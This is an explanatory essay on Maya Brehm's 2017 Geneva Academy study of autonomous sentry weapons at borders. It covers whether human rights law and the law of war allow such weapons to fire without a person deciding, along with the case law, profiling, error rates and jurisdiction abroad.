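# "Defending the Boundary": Maya Brehm's 2017 Geneva Academy briefing on autonomous weapons

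## What is "Defending the Boundary", and why does it say that only people can apply the law?

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon system that, once activated, detects, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Maya Brehm's *Defending the Boundary* is a 71-page legal study of such weapons. Brehm was a researcher at the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, which published the study in May 2017 as Academy Briefing No. 9. She examines one possible use of AWS, guarding a border or a perimeter, and asks what international law requires of the people who would use them. She concludes that human rights law permits almost no use of AWS in policing, and that the law of war permits limited use, provided that people actively control each attack.

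The study completed the Geneva Academy's research project *Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Humanitarian and Human Rights Law*. It followed a 2014 briefing on the same subject by Milena Costas Trascasas and Nathalie Weizmann. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs supported the research, but the views are Brehm's own, according to a disclaimer. Brehm also wrote a five-page research brief under the same title (2017) for policy makers and advocacy groups.

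Six people commented on the draft, and several of them worked for organisations with a position in the debate. Richard Moyes was managing partner of Article 36, a British disarmament group that had promoted "meaningful human control" over weapons since 2013. Neil Davison was scientific and policy adviser in the arms unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Michael Siegrist was a legal officer in the Swiss foreign ministry, which funded the work, and Merel Ekelhof was a doctoral researcher in Amsterdam. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of a March 2016 expert meeting that all four attended with Brehm, lists them in these posts. The other two commenters, Sandra Krähenmann and Ozlem Ulgen, had written on states' human rights duties and on human dignity, and Brehm cites both.

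Brehm openly counts herself among the commentators who view autonomous weapons as part of a longer trend towards automated killing, doubt that they are inevitable, and see a preventive ban as one way to steer the technology.

### Two bodies of law and an unfinished negotiation

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. It allows a party to attack some people and objects, such as enemy soldiers and tanks, because of what they are. But it forbids direct attacks on civilians and attacks likely to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and it requires attackers to take all feasible precautions. International human rights law (IHRL) protects individuals against abuse of state power, in peace and in war. Its standards for policing allow officers to use lethal force only as a last resort against an imminent threat of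 death or serious injury. States must also plan operations to minimize the need for lethal force, equip officers with alternatives to guns, and investigate killings by state agents.

IHL is usually more permissive than human rights law, but not on every point. Brehm cites the legal scholar Nils Melzer's observation that human rights law permits lethal force against anyone if it is absolutely necessary, whereas IHL prohibits direct attacks on certain categories of people even then. Both bodies of law can apply at the same time. The right to life continues in war, but a death that results from a lawful act of war does not violate it.

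The diplomatic debate in 2017 dealt almost entirely with IHL. It took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts particular weapons of war. States had met informally in Geneva in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and in December 2016 they set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which had not yet met when Brehm published. Its chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Gill, gave the dates of its first session as 13 to 17 November 2017 in his introduction to *Perspectives on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), a collection of papers from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

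States agreed that any use of an AWS must comply with IHL, but disagreed about when a use would comply and whether new law was needed. In the Geneva Academy's launch notice, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), Brehm said the study was timely partly because of the new expert group and two motions in the Swiss parliament for an international ban. She objected that the debate assumed AWS would be used in combat. The CCW deals with means of warfare, and most scholars had adopted the same focus, so few had asked what happens when a police force or a border guard uses one.

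### Why sentry guns

Brehm gives several reasons for choosing sentry systems. The technology was uncertain, but a border is a known place with known rules. Borders are also where people most often dispute whether a situation counts as war or peace, or as fighting or policing. Most important for her argument, defenders of autonomous weapon systems tend to cite border guarding as the use that is easiest to justify. Most commentators dislike the idea of an armed robot roaming in search of people to kill, and a gun that covers a fixed strip of ground looks defensive and limited by comparison.

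A fixed perimeter is a good test case, though it does not favour AWS in every respect. It is the easiest setting in which to limit where and when a weapon fires, but it is also where human rights law is most relevant, because the person targeted may well be a migrant, a smuggler or someone who is lost. Conclusions about border sentries do not automatically apply to an anti-ship missile.

Two of Brehm's examples were already in service. One is the Super aEgis II, made by the South Korean company DoDaam, which stands in the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. DoDaam advertises that the system can detect people at 3 kilometres by day and 2.2 kilometres at night, and that it can carry a 12.7 mm machine gun, a 40 mm grenade launcher or a surface-to-air missile launcher. An operator marks out the area for it to scan, and it can issue a warning before an attack. A 2015 BBC report that she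 relies on also placed the system at other sites, almost none of them normally a battlefield: Abu Dhabi's royal palace, a Qatari armoury, three Emirati airbases, and various pipelines, power plants and airports that it did not name.

Israel's Sentry Tech, on the border with Gaza, links sensors to remotely operated weapon stations with a machine gun. A later variant can also fire guided anti-tank missiles. The system's Hebrew name is Roeh-Yoreh, "Sees-Fires".

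Neither system was used as an AWS in 2017. On the Gaza border, an operator had to check the target through the weapon station's own cameras and then pull the trigger. A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting confirmed that Sentry Tech fired only by remote control, and another participant said the same of the Korean sentries. However, the original Super aEgis II could fire by itself. DoDaam began requiring a person to unlock the gun because customers were uneasy, and its engineers described that requirement as temporary. A 2007 *Wired* article likewise reported that the Israeli system was eventually meant to be a "closed loop" with no human in it. So what Brehm calls a "sentry-AWS", one that would fire without a human decision, was hypothetical in 2017 mainly because buyers and armies preferred to keep a person in control.

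*Autonomous weapon systems* (2021), by the Dutch advisory bodies AIV and CAVV, found that the development and use of AWS had increased significantly since 2015 and named Israel and South Korea among the states actively developing them. By 2025 the standard example in the legal literature had also changed. *Programmed to Obey*, by Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky (2025), starts from a drone that loiters over a battlefield, identifies a target by algorithm and fires a missile at it, and notes that the same technology applies to weapons on the ground and at sea.

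### Why a calculation is not a legal judgement

Everything Brehm later says about sentries depends on the premise that only people can apply the law. The argument for this premise has several steps, some stronger than others.

Brehm begins by pointing out that the rules on the use of force bind states and the people who act for them. This view is widely shared outside the campaign for a ban. She quotes the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, according to which the rules on attacks impose obligations on persons, and an inanimate object could not assume an obligation in any event. Switzerland, in a working paper for the CCW talks, found a presumption of human agency in a range of IHL provisions. Christof Heyns, a former UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, wrote that human rights law rests on an unspoken assumption that a human makes the decision to use lethal force.

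Brehm regards an AWS as an artefact, an object that people have made for a purpose and that has no intentions of its own. On this view, it makes no sense to treat it as having rights or to hold it accountable for harm. She notes that not everyone agreed, since a 2016 draft report in the European Parliament had suggested a kind of electronic personhood for the most sophisticated robots.

Brehm's most contestable claim is that an AWS calculates and does not make legal judgements. She draws on Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, who distinguish rules from standards. A computer can apply a rule, as when it works out the path of an artillery shell. A standard, such as "reasonable" or "excessive", does not fix the right answer in advance. Lieblich and Benvenisti found it hard to imagine a computer applying a standard, for example to decide whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities.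 Brehm adds that to apply the law, someone must give an indeterminate norm a meaning that others can accept for the particular facts, and that the description of those facts already depends on norms.

Suppose a man walks towards a border fence at night with something long in his hands. Software can estimate a 0.83 probability that the shape is a rifle. A more accurate estimate would not settle whether he poses an imminent threat, or whether it would be reasonable to wait and shout a second warning. In Brehm's terms, the person who chose the probability above which the weapon fires did the interpreting, perhaps years earlier and without having seen the man.

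Brehm therefore concludes that people must keep the opportunity and the capacity to judge whether a use of force is lawful, and to act on that judgement. Autonomy makes this harder because the user of an autonomous weapon system cannot foresee every target, or exactly when and where each shot will be fired. The software works from a model of its surroundings, so an unanticipated change can make its behaviour unpredictable.

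Brehm does not conclude that people must control everything a weapon does. Her example is the landmine, which explodes without anyone deciding at that moment to set it off. States that have joined the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines must limit the effects by recording where the mines lie, fencing and marking the area, building in mechanisms that make the mines inoperable, and clearing them after a set time. Lawyers already accept, then, that a weapon may produce effects "on its own" within limits of space and time that people set beforehand.

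The same example also gives reason to doubt that fences are enough to regulate AWS. Many states decided that marking and recording could not adequately control the harm from anti-personnel mines, and in 1997 they adopted a treaty banning them. China, Russia and the United States did not join. Brehm concludes that the proper limits are open to dispute and can shift. The analogy is a sound reason to reject both the idea that autonomy is unlawful as such and the idea that a marked perimeter settles the matter. It doesn't show where the limits for a sentry gun should lie, because a gun with a range of kilometres, a camera and a loudspeaker differs from a mine in some ways that favour stricter limits and others that favour looser ones.

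### Competence and responsibility

The best-known dissent comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In a 2007 technical report that Brehm cites as the contrary view, he wrote that he was convinced that robots "can perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of". He gave his reasons at more length in the collection from UNODA. He argued that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target's identity is uncertain. It has no fear or anger, and it can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. Engineers can also design it to avoid forcing new information to fit an existing interpretation, an error that Arkin thinks contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

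Arkin also built a prototype, the "ethical governor". It blocks any attack that breaches a list of prohibitions taken from IHL and the rules of engagement, and it permits an attack only if a human commander has set an obligation to carry it out. He acknowledged that legal and ethical rules are abstract, that their terms are open to interpretation, and that they conflict in particular cases. In 2017 he thought battlefield use was probably "a decade or two away".

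Arkin and Brehm contradict each other less than they appear to, because he predicts fewer unlawful deaths and she is concerned with who makes the legal judgements. A speed limiter keeps a lorry within the limit without applying traffic law. Similarly, a sentry gun might kill fewer innocent people than a frightened conscript does without making any legal judgement. Arkin's governor even fits Brehm's description, because people write the prohibitions and a commander supplies the obligation. But her premise doesn't answer his claim about deaths. If his forecast came true, anyone who insisted on human judgement would have to explain why it was worth the additional deaths.

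Brehm also criticizes a sentence in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a report by the same two Dutch bodies, the AIV and CAVV. They argued that meaningful human control is always essential and that people play a crucial role in the decisions before deployment. But they also wrote that autonomous weapons would not be able to "independently apply IHL for at least the next 10 years". Brehm objects that this implies a complex enough calculation would amount to applying the law, so that one need only wait. The ten years ended in October 2025. According to the AIV's *Advisory request Autonomous weapon systems* (2020), the two bodies had recommended reviewing their report after five years.

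Brehm's premise in fact joins two claims, and the progress of AI since 2017 affects them very differently.

One claim is that machines lack the competence to handle open-ended standards. This is less convincing now, at least in the form that Lieblich and Benvenisti gave it. It is no longer hard to imagine a computer working with the word "reasonable", since large language models can take a written account of an incident, set out how courts have read the term, and argue for a conclusion with reasons that a lawyer can check. A sentry has a harder job, because it has poor images, only seconds to decide, and people who may be trying to deceive it. A fluent argument is also not necessarily reliable. Still, those are engineering problems, and a legal argument that depends on them will hold only for a limited time, much like the Dutch sentence.

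The other is a claim about responsibility, that duties and accountability stay with people however capable the machine is or however well it does on benchmarks. A law clerk's draft may need no correction, but it becomes a judgment only when the judge signs it. Davison argues in his chapter of the UNODA collection that under IHL, combatants cannot pass their duties on to a weapon or its software and remain accountable for any breach. It is also not obvious that people would escape blame in practice. At the ICRC's 2016 meeting, a speaker compared two standards of criminal intent for a case in which an AWS attacks civilians. Under the rules of the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor would have to show that the programmer or operator meant the attack to happen or knew for certain that it would. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, it would be enough that the person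 knowingly accepted the risk, which makes the supposed gap in accountability much narrower.

Shany and Shereshevsky add an argument for human control that would hold even if AWS were more precise than soldiers and obeyed the law better. IHL permits the killing of enemy soldiers but hardly ever requires it, so a person with the legal right to shoot can decide not to. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that an AWS would systematically use as much force as the law allows, and that the freedom to hold back would vanish from war. They themselves cite Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller, who accuse participants in the debate of playing down human failings, and one can object that people have also used their discretion cruelly. One can also object that engineers could program restraint. But programmed restraint would be a policy fixed in advance, and Shany and Shereshevsky want to preserve a choice by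 someone who faces the case.

The claim about responsibility is the stronger half of Brehm's premise, but it settles less than the other half. Almost everyone accepts it, including governments that see no need for new law, and it leaves open when the human judgement has to happen. An officer who switches on a well-tested sentry weapon at dusk has made a decision and can answer for it in court, just as an officer who laid a marked minefield could. The conclusion that a person must decide on each shot requires a further rule, under which the shot's lawfulness depends on facts that nobody can know when the weapon is switched on. The policing standards are the obvious candidate, because they tie lethal force to what a particular person is doing at that moment.

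## Could an autonomous sentry lawfully be used in policing?

The simplest case is a state guarding its own border in peacetime. The law of war does not apply because there is no armed conflict, so the state is policing anyone who comes to the fence. It may control who crosses. It may also close off places such as ammunition depots and nuclear power plants, and safety may even require it to. But the right to keep people out does not include a right to shoot those who get in.

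In Europe the main rule is Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. It permits potentially lethal force only when "absolutely necessary" to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape from custody, or to put down a riot or insurrection. The force must also be strictly proportionate to its aim. As Brehm summarizes the case law, whoever fires must reasonably believe that the target poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury, even if the target would otherwise escape. The European Court of Human Rights also examines how the authorities planned the operation and what rules they gave their agents. This matters for an AWS because, once it is switched on, its users may contribute only the planning and the rules.

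Brehm derives from these tests a duty to individuate force, which means the state must justify each use of force by what the person it is used against is doing at that moment. She bases this duty mainly on judgments about mines and border guards.

### The cases

East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 and reinforced its border with West Germany with anti-personnel mines and "automatic-fire systems". These systems were fragmentation mines that hung on the fence and went off when someone touched a tripwire, though many people took them for robot guns. Border guards had orders to arrest "border violators" or "annihilate" them. After reunification, German courts sentenced three former East German leaders to between five and a half and seven and a half years in prison over the deaths of people aged 18 to 28 who had tried to cross.

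The three men complained to the European Court of Human Rights that their acts had not been crimes at the time. The court unanimously rejected the complaint in *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001). It held that the mines and automatic-fire systems, with their "automatic and indiscriminate effect", and the categorical orders to the guards flagrantly infringed rights in East Germany's own constitution. The force that killed the fugitives was not absolutely necessary. They were unarmed, often had only simple equipment such as ladders, and wanted only to leave.

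Brehm infers that the court objected to the categorical practice as a whole rather than judging the devices in isolation. She also points out that clear boundaries did not make the practice lawful. A former head of the East German border troops told the UN Human Rights Committee that the mines lay in military exclusion zones, behind high fences and warning signs, and that people knew the danger. Brehm finds the same argument among supporters of sentry guns in Korea, such as a Samsung engineer who said in 2007 that "when you cross the line, you're automatically an enemy."

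*Streletz* is an awkward precedent because the court was ruling on whether the convictions were lawful, and discussed weapons only as part of its reasoning. East Germany was also locking in almost its whole population, which is a much worse aim than keeping intruders out. Brehm answers that preventing illegal immigration, or guarding a pipeline or a palace, could hardly justify automated killing either. A later judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, *Karadeniz et autres c. Türkiye* (2024), supports her on immigration. Soldiers had fired at people trying to enter Turkey illegally from Iran, killing one man and seriously wounding another. The court held that the shooting was neither absolutely necessary nor proportionate as a way of making a lawful arrest.

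*Paşa and Erkan Erol v Turkey* (2006) is about precautions. Turkish security forces had mined the land around their station, where a nearby village grazed its animals. Erkan Erol was nine, according to Harvard Law School's *Anti-Personnel Mines Case Decided by ECtHR* (2006), when he and other children went in to gather their sheep and a mine exploded. He lost a leg. The judges unanimously found a violation of his right to life, although he survived. They found it incomprehensible that the army had mined a pasture and put only two widely spaced rows of barbed wire around it, as a summary in the Committee of Ministers' *Case of Pasa and Erkan Erol against Turkey* (2011) records. (The committee supervises how states carry out the court's judgments.)

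The court did not dispute that the mines were meant to protect the security forces, and it accepted that the state had not intended to endanger the boy. Brehm therefore concludes that human rights law does not completely rule out automated kill zones. But if anyone who walks in can trigger the weapon, the state must effectively keep out everyone it may not lawfully kill. She doubts this can be done in practice. A few North Korean defectors and, once, a South Korean civilian have made it through even the Demilitarized Zone in Korea.

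The duty may be lighter than she suggests. In December 2016, five months before her study appeared, the same court decided *Sarıhan v Turkey*, which her chapter on policing does not mention. In 2003 a mine had badly injured a 12-year-old shepherd in a field 150 metres from his village. The field had barbed wire, warning signs and a watch post, but the two soldiers in the post could not see all of it. A military inquiry blamed the parents, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2006, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Euro Court finds Turkey rightful in mine zone incident*. Five of the seven judges found no violation. They reasoned that the villagers knew or should have known of the danger, that a boy of 12 could understand it, and that complete protection was impossible because human conduct is unpredictable.

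The legal blog Strasbourg Observers (2017) criticized the ruling for treating a child as an adult, and noted that the same minefield had seriously injured a 13-year-old in 2006. The criticism is persuasive, but the ruling stands as a precedent. After *Sarıhan*, *Erol* looks more like a duty to take adequate precautions than a duty to keep everyone out, and judges disagree about what is adequate. *Sarıhan* would probably help the user of a sentry gun less than it helped the Turkish army. The soldiers never saw the boy, but a gun with a camera has the person in view before it fires, so its users could not easily argue that they had no chance to notice him.

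*Kakoulli v Turkey* (2005) is more important for Brehm's argument because it concerns a shooting by people, who, unlike mines, can tell a child from a soldier. The man was shot in a closed zone at the ceasefire line that has divided Cyprus since 1974. The court considered his failure to obey a warning and the suspicion that he had a weapon, but neither released the authorities from assessing whether lethal force against him was absolutely necessary. The court expected them to retain "the ability to assess all parameters" and to organize their actions so as to minimize the risk to life. In *Kallis and Androulla Panayi v Turkey* (2009), a Cypriot guard had crossed the same line to greet his Turkish counterpart. The authorities had to make the same assessment even though he wore an enemy uniform.

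### Would better recognition solve the problem?

Engineers at DoDaam, the maker of the Korean sentry, hoped to develop systems that could recognize an enemy by his uniform. Even a system that did this without error would have shot the guard in *Kallis*. Brehm argues that everyone has the right to life, not only "innocent civilians". A convicted murderer climbing a prison wall has it too. Identifying someone as an enemy or a convict doesn't establish that he is about to kill anyone or that a warning would fail. Programmers of such a system settle the targeting decision in advance, which Lieblich and Benvenisti call "pre-binding". They argue that this conflicts with the duty to consider how a specific act would affect the individual in the circumstances of the moment.

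In *Streletz*, the court objected to weapons that were both automatic and indiscriminate, and it had no reason to say which mattered more. If it was the indiscriminate effect, the objection does not apply to a sentry that can discriminate accurately. The orders to the guards support Brehm's argument better. A guard could see that a 20-year-old with a ladder threatened nobody, and the court still condemned the order to shoot. The cases therefore rule out a machine that shoots whoever crosses, however good its sensors are.

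They are much less clear about a machine that fires only at someone who is already shooting at people. Its rule would depend on the person's conduct at that moment, as individuation requires. Brehm's argument against such a machine relies on the passage in *Kakoulli* about assessing all parameters and on her premise that a calculation is not a legal judgement. A court could extend *Kakoulli* to rule out such a machine, but the judges in that case were not considering software. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, in a general comment on the right to life that Brehm quotes, does require the people who act for the state to keep personal control over the release of force itself. But a general comment is guidance on a treaty, and the African treaty does not bind European states.

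Another objection applies even to a narrowly programmed sentry. Police may usually kill only to save a life, often their own. If a sentry gun replaces the guards, an intruder who fires at it is damaging property and no longer endangering them, which removes a main reason for lethal force. Heyns adds that programming the gun means deciding in advance whether to kill, on hypothetical facts, when no emergency makes so grave a decision unavoidable.

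This argument works well for an empty stretch of border and less well for a reactor or a barracks, where people inside may still need defending. But even there, the need for speed is seldom a reason to leave out the operator. If a gun can detect people at 3 kilometres, someone walking towards it needs about half an hour to reach it, and a car at 60 kilometres an hour needs three minutes.

Brehm leaves open an exception for cases where even a second's delay is too long. Heyns imagines a hostage-taker who is exposed for a split second, too briefly for a police sniper to react, but long enough for a system with facial recognition to fire. The system would have to operate within very narrow limits of time and space and under constant, active human supervision. It would also have to be certain to hit the hostage-taker and not, say, his brother or a hostage whom he has forced to hold a gun. The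 exception fits Brehm's theory because people have already judged this particular man on what he is doing in this situation, and the system determines only when to fire.

Brehm's example of a prisoner-of-war camp shows that the duty to individuate doesn't disappear when a war begins. In the example, an AWS around the camp fires at any prisoner who tries to escape. Brehm considers such a system unlawful under both bodies of law, even though the same army could lawfully have attacked these enemy soldiers before their capture. The Third Geneva Convention describes the use of weapons against prisoners of war as an extreme measure, which warnings must always precede. A 1960 Red Cross commentary adds that even when a prisoner crosses an established "death line", "Fire may not be opened automatically." The commentators were presumably thinking of guards who shoot as a matter of course, but their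 rule would also exclude a machine set to fire at anyone who crosses the line.

### Sentries that are not meant to kill

Many patrol robots carry weapons that their makers call non-lethal. In 2004, the US Air Force's news service described an episode in which a robot named Scout used pepper spray on an intruder who had ignored its controller's commands. The maker of the RiotBot advertises that it can fire more than 700 pepper rounds a minute. Brehm asks for essentially the same individual human control over these robots as over those with lethal weapons.

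One of her reasons is that the label "non-lethal" describes a weapon's design, while the harm also depends on how someone uses it and who is hit. The Strasbourg court once described the tear-gas grenades that had killed a demonstrator as both "lethal force" and "potentially lethal force" in a single paragraph. Her other reason is that the legal character of a stop can change during it. Holding someone briefly to check his identity restricts his freedom of movement. If the restraint becomes more intense, it becomes a deprivation of liberty, and the state then owes him more protection. The court treats the difference as one of degree. In a case from Azerbaijan, border officers held a passenger at an airport because of a database error, which a human official corrected in time, and the court found no deprivation of liberty.

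This part of the argument is weaker than the part about lethal force. Someone wrongly stopped by a machine can usually complain afterwards and win compensation, and people don't expect an official at every locked turnstile. The airport case supports having someone on hand to correct mistakes quickly, but it doesn't show that an official must approve each stop beforehand. Brehm's stricter demand is easier to defend for pepper spray or electric shocks, which can seriously injure people.

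### Profiles and accepted errors

Brehm's other argument concerns how a system selects a target, well before anyone fires. To pick out suspicious people, a system has to watch everyone. A sentry confined to a strip of land watches only the people who come near it, but its users could connect it to cameras and databases elsewhere. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2016 that even the fight against terrorism could not by itself justify the general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data.

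Profiling categorises people by observable traits and then infers something about them that cannot be observed. Brehm objects that it predicts a person's behaviour from how other people have behaved. In *Shimovolos v Russia* (2011), the Strasbourg court found that police had acted unlawfully by taking measures against a human rights activist because his name was in a database of potential extremists. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a data search for terrorist "sleepers" that used criteria such as age, faith and country of birth and affected 200,000 to 300,000 people. It held that only a concrete threat could justify such a search.

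The risk of discrimination adds to the problem. States may not subject people to checks or force solely or mainly because of their ethnicity, sex or religion, and a measure that falls more heavily on one group needs an objective justification. A system that learns from past data can reproduce past discrimination without anyone intending it. Brehm acknowledges that this problem is not unique to weapons. A gun that simply reacts to movement hardly profiles anyone, so the objection applies to the more sophisticated systems that engineers might build to avoid indiscriminate shooting.

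European border authorities have since moved in this direction, though with software that sorts people rather than using force against them. Rinaldi and Teo (2025), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Border and Migration Control*, describe tools that forecast migration, flag travellers as risks and recognize faces. They warn of biased results and of decisions that are not clearly explained to the people affected. In the EU, emotion recognition, which infers feelings and intentions from faces, voices and movements, had only been tested. Rinaldi and Teo fear that such technology could blur the line between criminal intent and a criminal act. This is a problem for attempts to meet the duty to individuate with better software, because a sentry that tried to judge each person's intentions might be less categorical but would have to rely on this kind of inference.

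Brehm calls a further problem "calculated blindness". Whoever configures the system must decide how many errors to tolerate. The following numbers are invented, purely as an illustration. Suppose that 10,000 people come near a fence in a year and 10 of them are real threats. A classifier catches 99% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

- threats flagged: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9
- harmless people flagged: 0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9
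- share of flagged people who are threats: 9.9 ÷ 109.8 ≈ 9%

The system flags about 110 people, and about 100 of them are harmless even though the classifier is "99% accurate", because threats are so rare. If the false-alarm rate were cut to 0.1%, about half of those flagged would still be harmless. The rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 for only one flagged person in a hundred to be harmless.

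The example shows that a classifier can be quite good and still be a terrible way to decide whom to shoot. The classifier would be useful as an alarm, since a guard could check 110 people much more easily than 10,000. The example is not evidence of the error rates of real sentries, or of how often human guards shoot the wrong person. Even perfect accuracy would not make the gun lawful, because a real threat may still surrender or turn back.

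M. S. Swiatek, whom Brehm cites, argued in 2012 that probabilistic matching involves the deliberate targeting of noncombatants "as a statistically necessary function of the system". That seems too strong, because a police chief who arms a thousand officers also knows that some of them will eventually shoot an innocent person, and we don't say that he targets anyone. A better reason to worry is that if a misclassified person drops what he is carrying and raises his hands in a way the programmers did not foresee, no one is there to reconsider.

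Brehm compares this with mandatory death sentences, which the US Supreme Court rejected in 1976 because they treated convicts as "members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass". The comparison is imperfect, since a court has months to hear a defendant and a police officer may have two seconds, though even that can be long enough to notice that a supposed rifle is a crutch.

### Explanation and remedy

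When state agents kill someone, human rights law requires an effective investigation, one that can establish whether the force was justified and identify those responsible. Brehm concludes that a weapon whose technology made this impossible would itself violate the right to life. People must be able to explain intelligibly how the weapon's inputs led to its classification. She cites a 2013 case in which the Strasbourg court ruled against Russia partly because Russia had not explained its method for distributing convicts among prisons.

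A sentry might help investigators because it can record everything. Control centres on the Gaza border reportedly filmed the area covered by Sentry Tech continuously, and film is often better evidence than a frightened guard's memory. But according to a report that Brehm cites, the Israeli army had refused to say how many Palestinians the system had killed, and recordings are of little use to victims' families who cannot see them. Footage of what a man did at the fence also may not show why the software classified him as a threat.

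Brehm also proposes that people should be able to go to court before anyone is shot. In *Roman Zakharov v Russia* (2015), the Strasbourg court let a man challenge secret surveillance without proving that the state had spied on him, because the law might affect him and he had no effective remedy in Russia. By analogy, a farmer whose field lies within range of an AWS could challenge its deployment, and the state would have to show that its safeguards worked. The analogy is reasonable, and an early challenge would be valuable because a remedy after a fatal shot comes too late for the victim.

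European data law offers only limited protection. An EU directive on police data, due to take effect in 2018, by default bars authorities from making significant decisions about people by purely automated means. A law can authorize exceptions if it provides safeguards, including the right to human intervention. But the directive does not cover national security activities, and a government is likely to describe an armed sentry on its border as a national security measure.

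## Which law applies abroad and in war, and how much human control does it demand?

Sentry weapons can also be used abroad or in war. Makers advertise them for temporary camps on missions abroad, and Israel's "kill zones" along the Gaza fence reportedly extend up to 1,500 metres into the Palestinian side. In such places, lawyers have to settle which rules apply before they can say whether a shot was lawful. Brehm discusses three disputes about which rules apply, all of which depend on what people controlled or intended.

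### Human rights duties abroad

Human rights treaties oblige a state to protect everyone within its "jurisdiction", which normally means everyone on its territory. A state that kills someone elsewhere is still bound by customary human rights law, which applies to all states and protects life in nearly the same terms. Whether a treaty also applies still matters, because treaties often allow the victim's family to take the case to a court.

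The Strasbourg court at first interpreted states' jurisdiction abroad narrowly. In *Banković v Belgium* (2001), it rejected a complaint about a NATO air strike in Yugoslavia because bombing people from the air did not bring them within the jurisdiction of the states responsible. In *Al-Skeini v United Kingdom* (2011), however, it held that people killed by British soldiers during security operations in south-east Iraq were within Britain's jurisdiction, because Britain had taken over the work of keeping order there. The court also found jurisdiction in *Jaloud v Netherlands* (2014), which concerned a death at a checkpoint, although the Netherlands was not an occupying power in Iraq.

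Brehm stresses that Dutch soldiers did not man that checkpoint, and infers that a state's own agents need not be directly involved. This would help the family of someone killed by a sentry gun. The inference is a little generous, because people were in charge at the scene. In *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights described the checkpoint's personnel as under Dutch command and direct supervision.

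In both Iraqi cases, the state was also responsible for security in the area. An AWS that fires into an area its owner does not police is closer to *Banković*, and the scholars Brehm cites disagree about such cases. Marko Milanovic reads *Al-Skeini* as excluding drone strikes. Melzer thinks that a state with enough power to carry out a targeted killing has enough to owe the victim a duty. However, he means the killing of someone picked out individually, and an AWS may only recognize a type of target. Frederik Rosén argues that long surveillance by a drone that can strike at once is an intense form of control, but with an AWS there may be nobody watching.

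Some lawyers had proposed that mass surveillance gives a state "virtual control" over people abroad. Brehm's own argument extends this to people within range of an autonomous weapon. If surveillance might be enough for control, she argues, then surveillance under threat of attack must be, especially when people don't know what would make the weapon fire and may be unable to get away. This describes the power of such a weapon well, but the proposal it builds on was contested. She calls the argument compelling and the law uncertain, which was fair in 2017.

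The European Court of Human Rights has since moved in both directions. In *Georgia v Russia (II)*, it held by eleven votes to six that the active fighting of 8 to 12 August 2008 fell outside Russia's jurisdiction (*Judgment in the case concerning the armed conflict*, 2021). The majority reasoned that when armies fight for an area in a "context of chaos", neither controls the area or the people in it. A scholarly article, *The 2021 ECtHR decision in Georgia v Russia (II)*, calls the reasoning "rife with inconsistencies" but does not try to show that the outcome should have been different.

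The 2021 judgment left open the possibility of jurisdiction over isolated and specific acts that involve some proximity. The Geneva Academy, which intervened in the later Ukraine case, cited *Pad v Turkey* (2007) and argued that a drone strike could qualify too. In *Pad*, Turkish helicopters had fired on people near the Iranian border, and the court found that the victims were within Turkey's jurisdiction whatever their exact location. The case is probably the most useful precedent for a border sentry, which also fires at particular people close to the border.

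In July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights held that people hit by Russia's attacks across Ukraine were within Russian jurisdiction until 16 September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention. The Court found the planned attacks "wholly at odds with any notion of chaos". *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (Khachatryan, 2025) reports that France and the United Kingdom had urged the Court to require territorial control or custody. The paper concludes that launching and directing sustained, organized attacks is now enough to establish jurisdiction.

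That reading seems slightly too broad. The judges also relied on Russia's aim of taking Ukrainian territory, so the ruling does not clearly cover a state that fires one autonomous weapon across a border without seeking territory. The ruling does help Brehm in another way, because the judges treated planning as part of what gave Russia authority over the victims, and planning is most of what people do when they use an AWS. The UN Human Rights Committee goes further by asking whether a state's activities affect someone's right to life in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. A gun set to shoot whoever comes within range would easily meet that test.

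### Can a sentry start a war?

Suppose a badly configured sentry gun on a border fires at foreign soldiers in peacetime. Most scholars think that even brief, limited force between two states can begin an international armed conflict, so one burst from the gun might seem to be enough. IHL would then apply, and each army could lawfully attack the other's soldiers because of their status.

Brehm answers that an AWS cannot start a war "on its own". She draws on a 2015 doctoral thesis by Djemila Carron, who argues that force begins a war only if it has a direct causal link to a state's intention to fight another state. That intention usually appears in the state's orders to its agents. On this view, which the ICRC shares but others dispute, neither a mistake nor an act that exceeds a soldier's authority begins a war. Carron adds that laying a mine has no immediate violent effect, and that when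 the mine explodes later, the link to anyone's intention may be too remote.

Brehm treats the sentry the same way. If nobody deployed it to fight another state and nobody decided to fire, there is no war, and human rights law still governs the shot. The policing standards protect the soldiers as they would anyone else at the fence.

This is sensible, since it would be absurd for a software fault to strip two armies of their peacetime protection. But Brehm's rule covers less than "on its own" suggests, because it fits a malfunction much better than a weapon that works as planned. If engineers set a gun to recognize the neighbour's uniform and fire at it, the settings look very much like an order, and the shot carries out an intention people had formed earlier. The rule also gives a convenient excuse to a government that attacked deliberately. As Carron accepts, a state under fire may presume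 that the force is hostile, so its army may shoot back before anyone has examined the software.

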